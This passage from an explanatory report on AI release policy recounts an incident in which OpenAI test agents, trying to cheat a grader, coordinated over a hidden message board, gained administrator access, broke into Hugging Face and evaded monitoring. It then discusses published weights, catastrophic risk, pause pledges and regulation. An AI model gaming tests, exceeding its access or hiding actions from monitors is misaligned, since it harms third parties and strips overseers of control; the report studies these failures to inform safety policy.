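The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

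| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on an internal service and used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Monitoring software raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service, then set up a new message board on the repaired version | Repaired the service and restarted the hacking tests |
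| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research systems | Got an alert, began stopping the tests and traced the break-in |

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Many agents had already found a way to get the expected answers, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked their method. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

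OpenAI had evidence roughly six weeks before the break-in, but the people who saw it and the people who could stop the tests did not connect it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI also had software that looks for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had refined its monitoring with hindsight.

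The break-in happened before any customer had used the model, which also shows that an adaptive process has to begin before release. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before the model goes to outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

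Later events suggest OpenAI is getting better at noticing problems. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company contained it. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

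### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can correct it for every user at once. It cannot do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model on their own computers.

Safety classifiers, account bans and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not included with released weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so its effects are included, but someone who has the weights can remove them with further training. The developer also sees no logs of how others use the released model, so it may never learn about the misuse that would justify a correction.

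The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. People usually install security updates for ordinary software because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who wants to misuse a model has the opposite incentive and will keep the old file. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, the developer asks them to delete it, and 99% agree. The 100 people who keep it are probably the ones the developer worries about most.

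Theft has the same effect, so protecting the weights is part of keeping a hosted model correctable. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. But in its February policy it dropped its unilateral promise to reach a security level that would protect weights against theft by hostile states, and it now recommends that level for the whole industry.

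Publishing weights still lets outside researchers examine the model closely, and it means no company or government can cut off users, as British hospitals were cut off from Fable 5. A developer that wants these benefits could offer the model as a hosted service first, fix the problems it finds, and publish the weights later. That would catch ordinary failures, but not the misuse that becomes possible only once the guardrails are gone.

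### Small harms and catastrophes

Learning from mistakes works well when each mistake is small. Suppose a first release causes $10 million of harm, and the lessons learned mean that each later release causes half as much harm as the one before. However many releases follow, the total stays below $20 million.

An adaptive process learns from harms after they occur, which works less well when the harm is a catastrophe. If each release has a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one in 20 releases is about 18%. Experience lowers that figure only if milder incidents come first and have the same causes. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for this reason. A biological weapon might be used without any such warning. A fast fix also doesn't help if a single answer from the model was enough to enable the harm, as the exposure-window calculation showed.

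A good record can also be misleading. Suppose 99% of incidents cost $1 million and 1% cost $10 billion, so the average is about $101 million. After 50 incidents, a company has a 60% chance of having seen only $1 million ones. If it then estimated the average cost from its own record, its estimate would be about 100 times too low.

Even small harms may be unbearable for the people who suffer them. The women whose photos Grok altered got no benefit from the release and had no say in it. An adaptive process uses their injury as information to improve the next version, and this is easier to justify if the developer could not have foreseen the harm and compensates the victims.

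### Will developers act on the signs?

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a safety policy that committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

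Anthropic's old pledge to pause was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force a pause. Williams and Freund conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, but they concede that something is lost without the pledge, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious.

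Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of every rival and has no strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay if all its rivals with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although that is when commercial pressure is greatest.

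Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. It met one almost three months early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers, and by its own comparison the system did at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined.

Since it dropped the pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down voluntarily.

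| Developer | What it paused in 2026 | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to its long-running model | The model evaded its restrictions |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| Anthropic | The start of training its next model, for at least six weeks, and the general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei |

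OpenAI's three pauses each followed an incident, although concern about Astra contributed to one. They show that a company will act after something goes wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of foresight. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as ready to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." He calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap were three months, the delay would take up almost half of it.

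Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, so it may have hurt the company less with investors than one might expect. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would wait a year while a rival overtook it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

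A company's voluntary measure can also fall far short of what its leader would ask of the whole industry. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, whereas Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry.

### Lessons from conditional drug approval

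Medicine has a formal way to release a product first and learn more about it later. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that suggests it will benefit patients. The manufacturer then has to run follow-up trials, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail.

In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on the condition that a follow-up trial be done. The trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. Even a regulator with clear powers can act slowly on evidence it asked for. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a follow-up trial be under way before approval. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to fund an independent study of misuse, have it running before release, and publish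 the results by a fixed date.

The comparison with drug trials fails because a drug stays the same throughout its trial, while developers keep changing their models and guardrails. Attackers can also study guardrails and plan ways around them, whereas a disease can develop resistance to a drug but cannot plan. Side effects mostly harm patients who agreed to take the drug, but victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. Finally, the FDA can stop pharmacies from selling a drug, and the remaining pills soon run out, but people can keep using copies of a published model indefinitely.

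### Proof before release, hard limits or less caution

The developer earns the revenue from a model while other people bear much of the risk, so supporters of proof before release argue that the developer should have to show the model is safe before anyone else has to show it is dangerous. Anthropic partly agrees. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its most capable models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, ideally with third parties judging the arguments. Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block releases, and even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable.

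Current methods cannot strictly prove that a model is safe. CNAS explains that a model learns which requests to refuse from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some harmful requests will always get through. Requiring strict proof would therefore keep every capable model off the market, including those that defenders use. Supporters of the requirement can reply that developers should hold back a model that nobody can show to be safe. That is persuasive when a mistake could kill thousands of people, but not when the likely harm is a flattering chatbot that the developer can roll back in a day. A safety case that outsiders check is a more achievable standard. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases, but its own staff and board oversee the decisions.

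Supporters of hard limits worry that an adaptive process lets people under commercial pressure reinterpret a rule when it becomes expensive to follow. Anthropic's dropped pledge is a good example. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to break free, and the commitment was useful only because he could not revise it.

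Limits on what developers do avoid the usual objection to limits on a model's abilities, which is that such limits are hard to measure and soon out of date. For example, OpenAI has decided to train frontier models without live internet access. An inspector could check compliance with that rule without knowing how capable the model is, and a government could apply it to every company, which would remove the worry about careless rivals.

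Other critics think developers and governments ask for more caution than the evidence supports. The Hong trial found no clear benefit to novices from using AI models in the laboratory. Officials forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak whose seriousness they never publicly established. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, for fear of misuse. It now cites that decision as an example of caution out of proportion to a model's apparent power. Precautions also delay benefits, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education.

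Mowshowitz replies that people who remember the GPT-2 decision only as silly, without understanding why it was a mistake, will draw the wrong lesson from it. An unnecessary precaution for a weak model does not show that precautions for strong ones are unnecessary, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company. A lack of evidence also means little when tests are poor and developers control the logs. But the critics are right to object to precautions, such as the June order against Fable 5, that are imposed without stating what evidence would be enough to lift them.

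### Where each approach fits

| Approach | Conditions under which it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release without extra precautions | An equally capable model has been in safe public use, and the developer can restore the old version | A minor update that has passed tests for flattery |
| Adaptive process | Likely harms are small and visible, the developer hosts the model, and someone who watches it can stop it | Most everyday chat and coding |
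| Strong safety argument, checked by outsiders before release | One failure could be catastrophic, a single answer could do the harm, or nobody could undo the release | Publishing the weights of a model that writes working exploits |
| Fixed limit | Outsiders can easily check compliance, every competitor has to follow the limit, and there is strong pressure to reinterpret it | No live internet access while training frontier models |

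One model may need all four, because its functions differ in how much harm they can do. A developer could adapt its filters for school biology questions each week while keeping exploit writing behind staged access until outsiders have checked the safety argument. The developer would also need to reconsider these choices when conditions change. For example, if it can no longer staff its monitoring at night, it should restrict the functions that depend on a quick response until it can.
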